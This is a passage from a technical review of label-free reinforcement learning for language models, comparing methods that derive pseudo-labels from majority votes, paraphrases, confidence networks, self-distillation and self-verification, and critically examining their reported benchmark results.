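Some rewrites also change the problem. Wang, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet solve 200 grade-school problems before and after rewriting. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98% to 87%, and it gave the same answer to both versions 89% of the time. Claude's results were almost identical. Both models could solve nearly all the originals, so roughly one rewrite in ten must have changed the problem or made it unclear, though the researchers consider the rate of agreement high. One faulty rewrite from another problem set turned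 an algebraic minimisation problem into a muddled story about four children carrying water to their bath tubs.

Faulty rewrites do more harm under the harmonic mean than in a pooled vote. If 14 of the 16 original samples have the answer 36 and none of the rewritten ones do, 36 scores zero, and any answer that appears once in each set scores higher.

Self-Harmony still ranked first among the label-free methods in 28 of 30 settings (five models on six benchmarks), including three ties. It averaged 50.8% across all 30, compared with 47.3% for the plain vote, which was given the same total number of samples. The advantage was 6.3 points with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct but only 0.1 with Qwen3-8B-Base, the strongest model. When the researchers kept the two wordings but used each one's own majority answer, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 1.2 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 0.8 for Qwen3-8B-Base.

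Early in training, the harmonic mean gave more accurate labels than a pooled vote, but the difference then shrank to zero. Wang, Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that training has stabilised. The difference would also disappear if wrong answers had become dominant under both wordings.

### Labels from another wording or an older model

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also uses paraphrases but keeps the two counts separate. In its first variant, Co-rewarding-I, the majority answer for each wording becomes the label for the other. In the table above, samples for the original wording would earn a reward only for answering 12. None of them did, so they would cause no update, whereas a plain vote would have reinforced the ten 42s. Samples for the new wording would earn a reward for answering 42, which two of them did. Swapping labels therefore wouldn't teach the model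 36, but it would weaken the support for a mistake tied to one wording. If both majorities were 42, swapping would have the same effect as a plain vote.

Co-rewarding-II leaves the question alone and takes the vote from a teacher, a second copy of the model that changes slowly. After each step, the teacher's parameters move a little towards those of the model in training:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

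If $\alpha$ were fixed at 0.99, the starting parameters would still make up half of the teacher after 69 steps. In practice $\alpha$ rises during training, so the teacher changes more and more slowly. This puts the method between TTRL's fresh votes and the fixed labels that Shafayat and colleagues found more stable. An error that arises during training takes longer to reach the labels. But the teacher starts as an exact copy of the student, so if the most common answer to a question is wrong at the outset, it still becomes the label. The second variant is therefore better suited to preventing collapse than to correcting a majority that starts out wrong. Co-rewarding-III combines the two ideas.

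When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH, the three variants scored between 80.8% and 81.4% on MATH-500, compared with 79.8% for the plain vote and 82.6% for gold labels. On AIME 2024, all three scored below the vote. On GSM8K, Co-rewarding-I reached 93.7%, compared with 87.3% for gold labels. The untrained model had scored 27.8% on these easy problems, but Wang, Huang and colleagues measured 84.8% for the same model, so most of the improvement probably came from giving answers in a form the scoring program could read.

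Co-rewarding-I did less well in a comparison by another group, Wang, Huang and colleagues, where it beat the plain vote in 13 of 30 settings and trailed it in 16. They used paraphrases from models the same size as the one being trained, whereas the original method used the much larger Qwen3-32B. If good paraphrases require a stronger model, part of the signal comes from outside the model being trained.

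### A second vote after suppressing the favourite

Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, object that paraphrasing can change a question's meaning, so they keep the question and alter the model. The current model first produces an ordinary group of samples. A temporary copy then takes one training step that makes its most confident tokens in those samples less likely, by reducing the loss $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is a token's probability. The copy produces a second group of samples and is then discarded. The pseudo-label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its frequencies in the two groups.

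This works if a popular mistake loses more support than the correct answer does. Du and colleagues' proof that their label is more accurate than the vote's assumes that the extra step suppresses the mistake and spares the correct answer. But the step suppresses whatever the model is confident about, which on many questions is the correct answer. Its strength also needs adjusting for each model. Too weak a step leaves the mistake in place, too strong a step damages the reasoning, and it is hard to tell which has happened without labels.

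Two other changes make the method more cautious. A sample that matches the pseudo-label gets a reward of 1, but one that matches the first group's majority answer still gets 0.5. Suppose the second vote makes 36 the label for a group with ten 42s, five 36s and one other answer. With ordinary rewards, each 42 would have an advantage of −0.67. The half reward shrinks this penalty to −0.45, which limits the damage if 42 was right. The method also trains on the second group's samples only when the leading answer's recent vote share averages more than one half, though those samples always count in the vote.

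The new label contributes the least of the method's components. Du and colleagues removed each component in turn from a run with Qwen3-8B-Base that averaged 56.3% over five benchmarks. Going back to the first group's majority answer lowered the average by 0.3 points, and removing the half reward lowered it by 0.9. Training on both groups all the time lowered it by 2.9 points, but this mainly shows that samples from the altered copy can do harm, a problem the plain vote never has.

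### Weighing agreement by reasoning and confidence

*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) treats a single group of samples as a network. Two samples are connected only if they give the same answer. The connection is stronger if their texts are similar, judged by the four-character sequences they share, and if the model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability of a sample's tokens, is high for both.

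To choose an answer, the method borrows a procedure from evolutionary game theory called replicator dynamics. Every sample starts with an equal share $x_i$ of the total, and repeated updates increase the shares of samples with better-than-average support:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i\,\frac{(Wx)_i}{x^\top W x}$$

The matrix $W$ holds the strengths of the connections between samples. One answer's group ends up with nearly all the share, and that answer becomes the pseudo-label. Majority voting is the special case where all connections between agreeing samples are equally strong, so the largest group always wins. Each sample in the winning group receives a reward between 0 and 1 depending on how well connected it is, and a question counts for more in training if its winning group is strongly connected.

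Mehrish and Vascon work out when a correct minority can win. If $n$ samples give the correct answer and a larger group of $m$ samples give a wrong one, the correct answer wins when

$$c_{\text{correct}} > \frac{m-1}{n-1}\;c_{\text{wrong}}$$

where each $c$ is the strength of the connections within a group, assumed to be uniform. For eight correct samples against 24 wrong ones, the connections in the correct group must be $23/7 \approx 3.3$ times as strong.

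Similar reasoning alone can't achieve that. With the paper's settings, a connection's strength before the confidence adjustment lies between 0.55 and 1, so the ratio can't exceed about 1.8. Eight correct samples could outvote at most 13 wrong ones, even if the correct ones were identical and the wrong ones shared only their answer.

The rest has to come from confidence, which multiplies the threshold by $e^{-\delta/\tau}$, where $\delta$ is how much more confident the model is in its correct samples and $\tau$ is a setting, here 0.25. Mehrish and Vascon put this factor at 0.29 in their data, which lowers the threshold from 3.3 to just under 1. But the same formula applies to a wrong minority. If the model is more confident in its wrong samples by the same margin, eight of them can outweigh 24 correct ones, which would have won a plain vote.

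CoRE raised accuracy over the untrained models by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for the plain vote, across seven models with six test sets each and three training runs per setting. The network without confidence gained about 19.5 points, and a confidence-weighted vote without the network gained about 20.5. This fits the prediction that neither is enough alone, though all these differences are small. CoRE scored higher than the plain vote in 27 of the 42 settings, tied in two and scored lower in 13. Its largest advantage was 7.5 points, on GPQA with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On three pairs of models and benchmarks chosen to compare speed, CoRE reached the plain vote's final accuracy in 54% to 70% fewer steps.

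Most of CoRE's advantage comes from levels 4 and 5 of MATH-500, the hardest two, which Mehrish and Vascon also used as separate test sets. CoRE beat the majority vote in 13 of 14 settings on those levels, but with only one of the seven models on the full MATH-500. They say that where the majority is reliable, the difference between CoRE and the vote is within the variation between runs. Qwen3-8B is an exception, scoring 88.6% on the full MATH-500 with CoRE and 90.3% with the vote, with standard deviations of 0.3 points or less.

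Some of the published figures also need checking. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct starts at 48.6% on MATH-500 but at only 5.9% and 4.8% on levels 4 and 5, which make up about half of MATH-500. For all three scores to be right, it would have to solve more than 90% of the other problems. The starting scores probably came from different prompts or scoring, which would inflate the gains over the untrained model but not affect the comparison with the vote. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B also have identical standard deviations for all four training methods on level 4, and again on level 5. Separate runs would be unlikely to produce this, so the reported precision on the most favourable test sets is doubtful.

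### Training on a whole solution

Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, accept the majority answer as it is and try to learn more from the samples that reach it. Their method, CANON, works as follows:

1. Draw 32 samples for a question and find the majority answer.
2. Among the samples with that answer, choose the one in which the model was most confident.
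3. Give this solution, along with the question, to a frozen copy of the model, which acts as the teacher.
4. Go through all 32 samples token by token and record which next tokens the teacher considers likely at each point.
5. Train the model to make the same predictions without seeing the solution.

For sample $y$, question $x$ and chosen solution $s$, the training loss is

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{JS}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\ \big\|\ \bar\pi(\cdot \mid x, s, y_{<t})\big)$$

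where $\bar\pi$ is the teacher and $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. A vote gives a sample one number, while the teacher gives a target for every token. In a sample that ends at another answer, these targets can show where its reasoning departs from the chosen solution.

In the main comparison, all methods trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 83 AMC problems. Accuracy on those problems rose from 66.0% to 76.5% with CANON and to 70.3% with TTRL. CANON took 1.2 GPU-hours and TTRL 8.1, because CANON generates samples only once. Three variants of label-free reinforcement learning, including two that discount or reject doubtful votes, reached accuracies between 69.6% and 71.0%. Training on gold labels raised accuracy to 79.6% and took 19.2 GPU-hours.

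The gains carried over to other benchmarks. Without further training, the CANON model scored 2.8 points above the TTRL model on AIME 2024, 1.3 on AIME 2025 and 3.9 on GPQA. When trained on a larger pool of 339 problems, CANON reached 41.7% on AIME 2024, versus 39.4% for TTRL and 39.0% for training on gold labels, but its majority-vote accuracy ended below the untrained model's. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so these differences are uncertain.

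To find out what the teacher contributes, Gkountouras and colleagues changed only what it read.

| What the teacher reads | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.0% | 43.9% |
| A placeholder without content | 66.6% | 44.8% |
| The majority answer alone | 69.5% | 47.2% |
| A solution to a different problem | 69.9% | 47.7% |
| A solution with the majority answer (CANON) | 76.5% | 54.6% |
| A solution with the correct answer | 76.9% | 62.5% |

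Most of the gain comes from the reasoning in the chosen solution. The last two rows also show the loss from wrong majorities, which is negligible on AMC, where the untrained model's vote was right on 83% of the problems, but 8 points on GPQA, where the vote was right on 62%.

Gkountouras and colleagues report that the model learned to solve problems it had never solved in 32 attempts. On AMC, pass@32 rose from 85.5% to 90.4%, a net gain of four problems. The net gain was three problems on AIME 2024 and five on AIME 2025, but pass@32 fell slightly on GPQA and MATH-500. Failing 32 times does not prove that a model cannot solve a problem. A model that succeeds in 2% of its attempts will fail all 32 about half the time, and could then succeed on new samples without any training. The net rise in pass@32 is therefore better evidence of learning than the individual problems the model newly solved,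 and the trained model stayed ahead when the researchers drew 64 new samples.

Some of the newly solved problems may also be ones that the model now finishes within the evaluation's limit of 4,608 tokens per response. On AIME 2024, only 32.5% of the untrained model's samples were right, yet the correct answer won the vote on every problem it solved at least once. That would be surprising if the failed samples contained many competing wrong answers. More likely, many of them were cut off before giving a final answer. Testing the same models with a higher limit would help settle this.

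The effect on each problem depended on the initial vote. Gkountouras and colleagues pooled 1,493 results from three models and called a vote confident if at least half the samples gave the leading answer.

| Initial majority answer | Cases | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, not confident | 239 | +21.5 points |
| Correct, confident | 875 | +4.3 points |
| Wrong, not confident | 338 | +2.6 points |
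| Wrong, confident | 41 | −3.0 points |

The loss in the last row looks small partly because, when at least half of a model's samples agree on a wrong answer, few of the rest are likely to be correct.

### Comparing the methods with the plain vote

The next table sets each method against the plain vote from the same paper. The averages weight every combination of model and benchmark equally.

| Method | Models | Test sets | Training runs | Plain vote | Method | Difference |
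|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Harmony | 5 (1.7B–8B) | MATH-500, GSM8K, AIME 2024, AMC, GPQA, MMLU-Pro | No spread given | 47.3% | 50.8% | +3.6 |
| Co-rewarding-I | Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH-500, GSM8K, AIME 2024, AMC | No spread given | 58.6% | 60.3% | +1.7 |
| Dual Consensus | 4 (1.5B–8B) | MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC, GPQA | No spread given | 42.7% | 44.4% | +1.8 |
| CoRE | 7 (1.5B–12B) | MATH-500, its levels 4 and 5, AIME 2024, AMC, GPQA | 3 per setting | 45.4% | 46.7% | +1.3 |
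| CANON | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | AMC | 3 for CANON | 70.3% | 76.5% | +6.2 |

We can't rank the methods by these differences, because the plain vote's results vary too much from paper to paper. After test-time training on MATH-500 with the vote, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 46.4% in experiments by Wang, Huang and colleagues and 59.6% in experiments by Du and colleagues. This 13-point gap is more than twice the largest difference in the table. Co-rewarding also trained on a separate set of problems, while the others trained on the test questions. CANON's figure covers only one model on 83 problems. The method improved scores on 34 of 35 combinations of models and benchmarks, but most of those results compare it with the untrained model, not with TTRL.

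The papers also differ in how they report scores. Du and colleagues describe theirs as averages over 16 independent seeds, but the seeds are 16 sampled answers per question from one trained model. They show how much that model's answers vary, not how much the outcome would change if training were repeated. Wang, Huang and colleagues report the peak score for any baseline that later declined but the final score for their own method, which if anything understates their method's advantage.

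In the experiments of Wang, Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 49.3% on AMC with the plain vote, 49.4% with Self-Harmony and 86.7% when it trained on the correct answers to the same questions. The last figure is a ceiling, since a model can memorise those answers, but Self-Harmony closed almost none of the gap between it and the plain vote.

### Errors that pass every test

All these methods take their evidence from the model that made the mistake, apart from any paraphrases that a larger model supplies. If the model treats dependent events as independent, as in the earlier example, rewording a probability problem won't correct the mistake. The wrong samples will share a faulty step, so their texts will be similar, and the model may be confident in all of them. The harmonic mean and CoRE would then choose the wrong answer, and CANON would teach the faulty solution token by token.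 Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reinforce an error when both of its votes agree on it. Samples alone still cannot expose a wrong majority when right and wrong answers show the same patterns.

Training can also erase the differences that these methods rely on. Self-Harmony rewards the same label under both wordings. If 42 becomes the label once, the next update makes it more common under both, and so more stable by Self-Harmony's measure. Rewarding a wrong answer also tends to raise the model's confidence in it, which strengthens its position in CoRE's network. CANON largely avoids this loop because it normally votes only once. When Gkountouras and colleagues repeated the procedure with new samples and an updated teacher, the second round added at most a point and the third reversed the gain. Either self-reinforcing errors or overfitting to a small set of questions could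 explain that reversal.

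## Limiting the damage when the vote cannot be trusted

Even when no better answer than the majority's is available, training can still limit the effect of a wrong majority answer. Five methods from 2025 and 2026 keep the vote but change the update, mostly when the votes are split. This matters particularly with GRPO, because its normalisation gives each sample in a weak majority a large advantage.

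### Withholding the label when the vote is close

SCRL (Selective-Complementary Reinforcement Learning), which Yan and colleagues published in March 2026, starts from the idea that a scattered vote is poor evidence for any one answer but good evidence against the rarest ones. It labels answers as follows:

1. The most frequent answer gets a positive label only if its vote share is at least 0.375 and exceeds that of the runner-up by more than 0.125.
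2. An answer gets a negative label if its share is below 0.125 and the model was at least as uncertain as average when producing it, as measured by token entropy.
3. Every other answer gets no label.

The reward for a sample with answer $a$ is

$$R = p(a)\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ positive}] + (p(a)-0.125)\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ negative}] - 0.1\,(\bar H(a)-\bar H)$$

where $p(a)$ is the answer's vote share, $\bar H(a)$ the average entropy of the samples that give it, and $\bar H$ the average over all samples for the question.

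In the eight-sample example, 42 has three votes, and its share of exactly 0.375 is just high enough for a positive label, but its lead over 36 is exactly 0.125, which is too small. The three stray answers each have a share of 0.125, which is too high for a negative label. No answer therefore gets a positive or negative label.

The model still learns from this question, however, because SCRL falls back on a certainty-based reward when it withholds its labels. The entropy term remains, and although it is tiny, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the factor of 0.1. Suppose the average entropy is 0.28 for the 42s, 0.22 for the 36s and 0.30 for the strays. The advantages are then −0.24, +1.67 and −0.87, so training favours the correct answer, 36. If the entropies for 42 and 36 were swapped, each 42 would get an advantage of +1.26, almost the same as under the plain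 vote.

Yan and colleagues support the use of entropy by showing that Qwen2.5-3B's correct samples had lower entropy on average than its incorrect ones, for example 0.245 compared with 0.272 on MATH-500. But these averages cover whole benchmarks, and easy questions probably have both lower entropy and more correct samples, so the difference need not hold between two answers to the same question.

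SCRL's margin also discards nearly all the votes that the correct answer would have won by chance. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer, 42, with probability 0.40 and the correct answer, 36, with probability 0.30. With 64 samples per vote, a normal approximation suggests that 42 gets the positive label in about 37% of votes, less than half as often as under the plain vote. But 36 gets it in only about 1% of votes, down from about 17%.

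With 32 votes per question, SCRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over five benchmarks to 49.3%, compared with 41.6% for TTRL. Most of that difference comes from Minerva, a set of physics-based problems, where SCRL reached 41.6% and TTRL peaked at 14.5% before deteriorating. On the other four benchmarks, SCRL's average lead over TTRL was 2.8 points. With Qwen2.5-3B, its lead over all five was 1.6 points, which shrank to 0.7 with 64 votes.

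The smaller model scored 2.1 to 4.0 points lower on Minerva with SCRL than with the plain vote. Yan and colleagues suggest that it lacked the necessary knowledge, and that correct answers in slightly different numerical forms split the vote, so few questions got a positive label. Withholding labels loses useful training examples when the most common answer is right despite a scattered vote. In the CANON results of Gkountouras and colleagues, the most common answer was right in 41% of the cases where it had less than half the votes, and training on those correct answers brought the largest gains.

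The negative labels seem important, since removing them lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 8.4% to 1.2%, although the difference is only about two problems. Yan and colleagues also report that these labels were almost always accurate on AMC. This is to be expected, because each question has only one correct answer and so most rare answers are wrong.

The results also depend on the entropy weight. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 22.8% on AIME 2025 with a weight of 0.1, but 19.0% with a weight of 0 or 0.2, the same as it scored with TTRL. Someone without gold labels would have no direct way to tell which weight works best.

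### Tracking a question from vote to vote

Lin and colleagues introduced TTRL-Guard in May 2026 and designed it to act during the extinction window. It uses the history of each question's votes, and its main signal is the flip rate over the last five votes.

The first mechanism shrinks the update for an unstable question. It multiplies the reward by $1 - 0.5\,\mathrm{FR}$, where FR is the flip rate, and removes another 30% if the flip rate is above 0.3 and the current winner has more than 60% of the votes. The paper applies this weight to the reward in one formula and to the loss in another. With GRPO, only weighting the loss can shrink the update, because GRPO's normalisation cancels any constant factor in a question's rewards.

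The second mechanism protects strong losing answers. While the flip rate is above 0.3, any losing answer with at least a quarter of the samples gets a small reward in a separate loss, which makes up at most 30% of the total loss. In the eight-sample example, 36 qualifies with two votes. The ordinary vote gives each 36 an advantage of −0.77, and the separate loss gives it +1.73. At the maximum weight these combine to $0.7 \times (-0.77) + 0.3 \times 1.73 \approx -0.02$, so the correct answer's probability barely changes. Each 42 still gets a combined advantage of +0.73.

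The third mechanism skips questions that were once contested and now have a settled majority, meaning the leading answer has averaged more than half of recent votes. It skips each such question with 70% probability, up to a quarter of all questions per step. Skipping slows further lock-in, but it cannot bring back a correct answer that the model no longer samples. The mechanism also skips questions that settled on the correct answer.

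The table gives average pass@1 over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500, with five runs per result. SCOPE, another label-free method, weights votes by the model's confidence in its reasoning steps.

| Model | Untrained | TTRL | TTRL-Guard | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.2% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3% | 42.3% | 45.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.7% | 59.5% |

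TTRL-Guard beat the plain vote on all three models, but SCOPE did slightly better on Llama and almost as well on Qwen3-4B. About two thirds of the gain on Qwen2.5-7B comes from AIME 2025, where the score rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, a difference of two or three problems.

Lin and colleagues put more weight on the number of problems that got worse. For Llama on MATH-500, the share classed as Degraded or Marginal Degraded was 60.2% with TTRL and 28.0% with TTRL-Guard, while the share that stayed reliably correct was 2.8% with TTRL and 32.0% with TTRL-Guard. Pass@1 differed less, at 52.1% with TTRL and 57.3% with TTRL-Guard. As in the TTRL runs, label accuracy and pass@1 don't match. Weighting the average change in each class by its size gives an 18-point fall in label accuracy during training with TTRL-Guard, although pass@1 rose by 13 points. The method probably protected some correct answers,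 but the class shares don't reliably measure how many.

TTRL-Guard also has many thresholds to set. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, changing the flip-rate threshold for the first mechanism moved pass@1 by up to 2.5 points, more than twice that mechanism's gain over the plain vote. A badly chosen threshold would have left the model below TTRL. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the settings may need tuning for each dataset, and say the method works best when initial accuracy is between about 30% and 70%.

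### Making cautious updates from split votes

PC-Dr.DPO, the method of Wang and colleagues, replaces GRPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses. In each pair, the winner gives the pseudo-label and the loser gives another answer. Let $\nu$ be the model's current preference for the winner, measured relative to a reference model. Ordinary DPO pushes on a pair in proportion to $1-\nu$, so it pushes hardest on pairs whose order the model disagrees with. PC-Dr.DPO also gives each of the question's pairs a weight:

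$$w_i = \frac{\nu_i^{1/\beta_x}}{\sum_k \nu_k^{1/\beta_x}}, \qquad \beta_x = 2\kappa$$

Here $\kappa$ is the vote share of the leading answer, and $\beta_x$ is a temperature unrelated to the penalty $\beta$ in GRPO. A split vote lowers the temperature, which shifts weight towards pairs that the model already orders in agreement with the label. Those pairs need little correction, so the update tends to be smaller.

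The effect is mild. For two pairs with $\nu = 0.6$ and $\nu = 0.4$, the weighted average of $1-\nu$ is 0.474 with a vote share of 3/8 and 0.488 with a share of 7/8, a difference of about 3%. In each round, the vote share has no effect until a gradient update moves the model away from the reference. Before that, the reference and the model are the same, since the reference is the model that drew the samples, so every $\nu$ is one half and all the weights are equal.

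Two other parts of the method may therefore contribute more. From the second round on, the program adds up how much the latest update raised the log-probability of each answer's samples and picks the answer with the highest total, rather than simply counting votes. This may help a correct answer that is becoming more likely, but it equally favours a wrong one that the update reinforced.

The other part is a cache that stores all the samples for a question the first time they agree. If a later majority disagrees with the stored answer, the program discards the new pairs and trains the model to imitate the stored responses. Without the cache, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58.4% to 56.3%. The cache prevents the model from forgetting unanimous answers, whether they are right or wrong.

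Wang and colleagues report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the strongest of three label-free baselines in 24 of 30 model-benchmark combinations. It won 18 of these and tied four, and in the other two every method collapsed. The clearest benefit is stability on the 1,351 mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. TTRL lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score on these questions from 39.5% to 10.9%, while PC-Dr.DPO raised it to 45.3%.

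It is unclear which component prevented that collapse, because the researchers tested the components only on AMC and MATH-500. Replacing the variable temperature with a constant one lowered Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score by 3.8 points on AMC and 1.0 point on MATH-500. Because the temperature changes the update so little, these differences may partly be due to variation between runs.

### Keeping other answers among the samples

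*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the loss of alternatives that leads to lock-in. Its method, EVOL-RL, gives every sample with the majority answer a reward between 0.5 and 1, and every sample with a minority answer a reward between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, a sample earns more if its reasoning differs from the others'. The program measures this difference by comparing numerical representations of the texts.

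The ranges don't overlap, so a minority sample never gets a higher reward than a majority one. If the rewards in the eight-sample example are spread evenly over both ranges, the three samples that answer 42 get advantages of +0.92 to +1.58, and the other five get −1.08 to −0.42. An unusual derivation of 36 gets a smaller penalty than the −0.77 it would get under the plain vote, but training still makes it less likely.

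EVOL-RL also adds a reward for token entropy and raises GRPO's upper clipping limit, which lets rare responses with a high advantage gain probability faster. These additions matter as much as the novelty rewards. When Qwen3-4B-Base trained on AIME 2024, its pass@16 on those problems was 40.9% with the full method, 35.6% without the novelty rewards and 26.7% with ordinary clipping.

TTRL's results in the same setting show lock-in especially clearly. Its pass@1 and pass@16 were both 16.7%, or 5 problems out of 30, so the model solved those five every time and never solved any of the others. EVOL-RL reached a pass@1 of 20.6%. On AIME 2025, which neither model had trained on, EVOL-RL's pass@16 was 42.0%, compared with 18.5% for TTRL and 30.0% for the untrained model.

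In a later revision, Zhou and colleagues compared EVOL-RL with TTRL, EMPO and two other label-free methods, all trained on MATH-500 with the same settings. EVOL-RL had the highest pass@16 on all three test sets. Its pass@1 was clearly higher on both AIME sets but level with EMPO's on MATH-500. The researchers did not tune each method separately, which may have favoured their own.

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) treats each answer in the group as the pseudo-label in turn, rather than choosing one. It computes the GRPO loss for each and combines the losses with weights that depend on vote share. If the weights were proportional to the votes in the eight-sample example, each 42 would get a combined advantage of +0.20, each 36 (the runner-up) would get zero, and each stray answer would get −0.20.

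RESTRAIN penalizes disagreement in two ways. If the leading answer has too few votes, it sets all rewards for the question to zero and gives every sample, including any correct ones, the same negative advantage. It also scales each question's updates by how strongly the model's samples agreed before training, so questions with high agreement count for more. This weight stays fixed during training so that growing agreement can't increase it.

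After training on about 14,000 DAPO problems, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 51.0% over six benchmarks with RESTRAIN, 42.2% with TTRL and 51.4% with gold labels. The near tie with gold labels depends on two science benchmarks. Gold labels gave higher scores on all four mathematics benchmarks, by 2.9 points on average. The paper's most striking figure, a 140.7% improvement over TTRL on AIME 2025, comes from another model, OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base, which scored 2.7% with TTRL and 6.5% with RESTRAIN, a difference of about one problem.

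Yan and colleagues later compared SCRL with RESTRAIN on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, taking RESTRAIN's scores from its own paper. SCRL scored higher on AIME 2024 (21.9% to 16.7%) but lower on AMC (36.1% to 40.0%). The gaps are only about two problems on AIME and three on AMC, and the scores come from separate experiments, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

### When a wrong answer wins decisively

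All five methods intervene mainly when votes are split or unstable, so they give little protection against a wrong answer that has led comfortably from the start. The table illustrates this with the advantage of a sample that has the correct answer, 36, when the wrong answer, 42, leads narrowly and when 42 has seven of the eight votes.

| Method | 42 has three votes, 36 has two | 42 has seven votes, 36 has one |
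|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | −0.77 | −2.65 |
| SCRL | Depends on entropy | −2.65 |
| TTRL-Guard | −0.02 at maximum protection | −2.65, at times reduced by 15% |
| EVOL-RL | −1.08 to −0.42 | About −2.5 |
| RESTRAIN, with proportional weights | 0 | −1.98 |

In the second case, SCRL gives 42 a positive label, so its advantages are identical to those of the plain vote. RESTRAIN's fixed weight can make matters worse, because it gives larger updates to questions on which the untrained model's answers strongly agreed. PC-Dr.DPO doesn't use advantages, but it would make the only correct sample the loser in every pair it forms, and the high vote share would make it less cautious.

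TTRL-Guard is the only one of the five with a penalty specifically for majorities that have never been contested. If the flip rate has never exceeded 0.3 and the average vote share is above 60%, the program reduces the update by 15%. It does this at most five times per question, so over a whole run the penalty removes at most the equivalent of three quarters of one ordinary update per question. The skipping rule never applies to these majorities because it requires an earlier contest.

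Decisive wrong majorities may be fairly rare at the start of training. In the pooled results of Gkountouras and colleagues, only 41 of 379 wrong majority answers had at least half the votes, so methods that focus on split votes can reach most of the initial errors. But any split vote that still reinforces a wrong answer makes the next vote less split, so these methods become less effective as the error grows. Distrusting every decisive vote would not be a good alternative, because in the same results 875 of the 916 majority answers with at least half the votes were correct.

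## Checking answers by something other than a vote

A vote cannot reject a wrong answer that all of a model's samples share, because it compares the answers only with one another. Checking an answer against the question can catch such an error. In a Countdown puzzle, for example, the player must combine given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 4, 6 and 8 and the target is 38. If every sample gives 8 × 6 − 4, the vote is unanimous, but evaluating the expression gives 44. This reveals the error even though no sample contains a correct expression, such as 8 × 4 + 6.

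A check doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the majority answers are wrong, and a check rejects wrong ones with probability $s$ and right ones with probability $f$. If training uses only the questions that pass, the share of wrong labels becomes

$$\varepsilon' = \frac{\varepsilon(1-s)}{\varepsilon(1-s)+(1-\varepsilon)(1-f)}$$

If $s$ equals $f$, the share stays at $\varepsilon$, and the check only discards data. The check helps only if it rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. This is hardest when the model checks its own work, because whatever caused a wrong answer may also cause the model to accept it.

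### The model as its own judge

SR-TTRL, from Wu, Tan and colleagues' *Beyond Majority Voting*, chooses a pseudo-label by comparing solutions instead of counting votes. It groups the samples by final answer, takes one solution from each group, and shortens each to its main steps. The model then compares the shortened solutions and picks the most plausible one, whose answer becomes the pseudo-label. In the eight-sample example, the correct answer, 36, and the wrong majority answer, 42, would each enter the comparison once, along with the three stray answers. Even among 64 samples, a correct answer that appears once and a wrong answer that appears 50 times would each be represented by one solution.

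On AIME 2024, SR-TTRL raised Qwen3-8B's pass@1 from 29.1% to 55.8%, 9.1 points above TTRL's 46.7%. TTRL has the same score in its own paper, but there the untrained model started at 26.9%. If the comparison reuses the published score, part of SR-TTRL's advantage may come from a different set-up.

Ignoring the counts also discards good evidence on questions where the majority is right. And if all the samples agree, there is no second solution to compare with the first.

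Whether a model can catch its own mistake depends on the kind of mistake. It may well notice a slip, such as a dropped sign, on a second reading. But a model that treats dependent events as independent will probably approve a solution that does the same.

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, measured how well models judge solutions before and after training. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

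| Benchmark | Answers right, untrained | Verdicts right, untrained | Answers right, trained | Verdicts right, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 50.1% | 54.0% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| AMC | 25.5% | 30.9% | 47.6% | 70.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 5.2% | 12.9% | 14.6% | 58.8% |
| GPQA | 29.9% | 35.7% | 36.2% | 58.4% |

A judge that approves every answer is right as often as the answers are. The untrained model's verdicts were only 4 to 8 percentage points more accurate than that. If the verdicts concern the model's own first attempts, as the evaluation procedure suggests, it rejected at most 14% of its wrong answers on AIME 2024. Qwen3-1.7B-Base showed a similar pattern. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did not, but its verdicts were little better than random guesses, at 51% to 57% correct.

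### Training the judge on the vote

CoVerRL trains one model both to solve problems and to judge solutions:

1. Draw 32 samples for a question and find the majority answer.
2. Ask the model to judge up to eight of the samples that give this answer. Drop the question unless more than half the verdicts are "correct".
3. Ask for the same number of verdicts on a sample with the least frequent answer.
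4. Reward "correct" verdicts on the majority answer and "incorrect" verdicts on the rare one.
5. Wherever a verdict is "incorrect", have the model write six revised solutions, and reward those that reach the majority answer.

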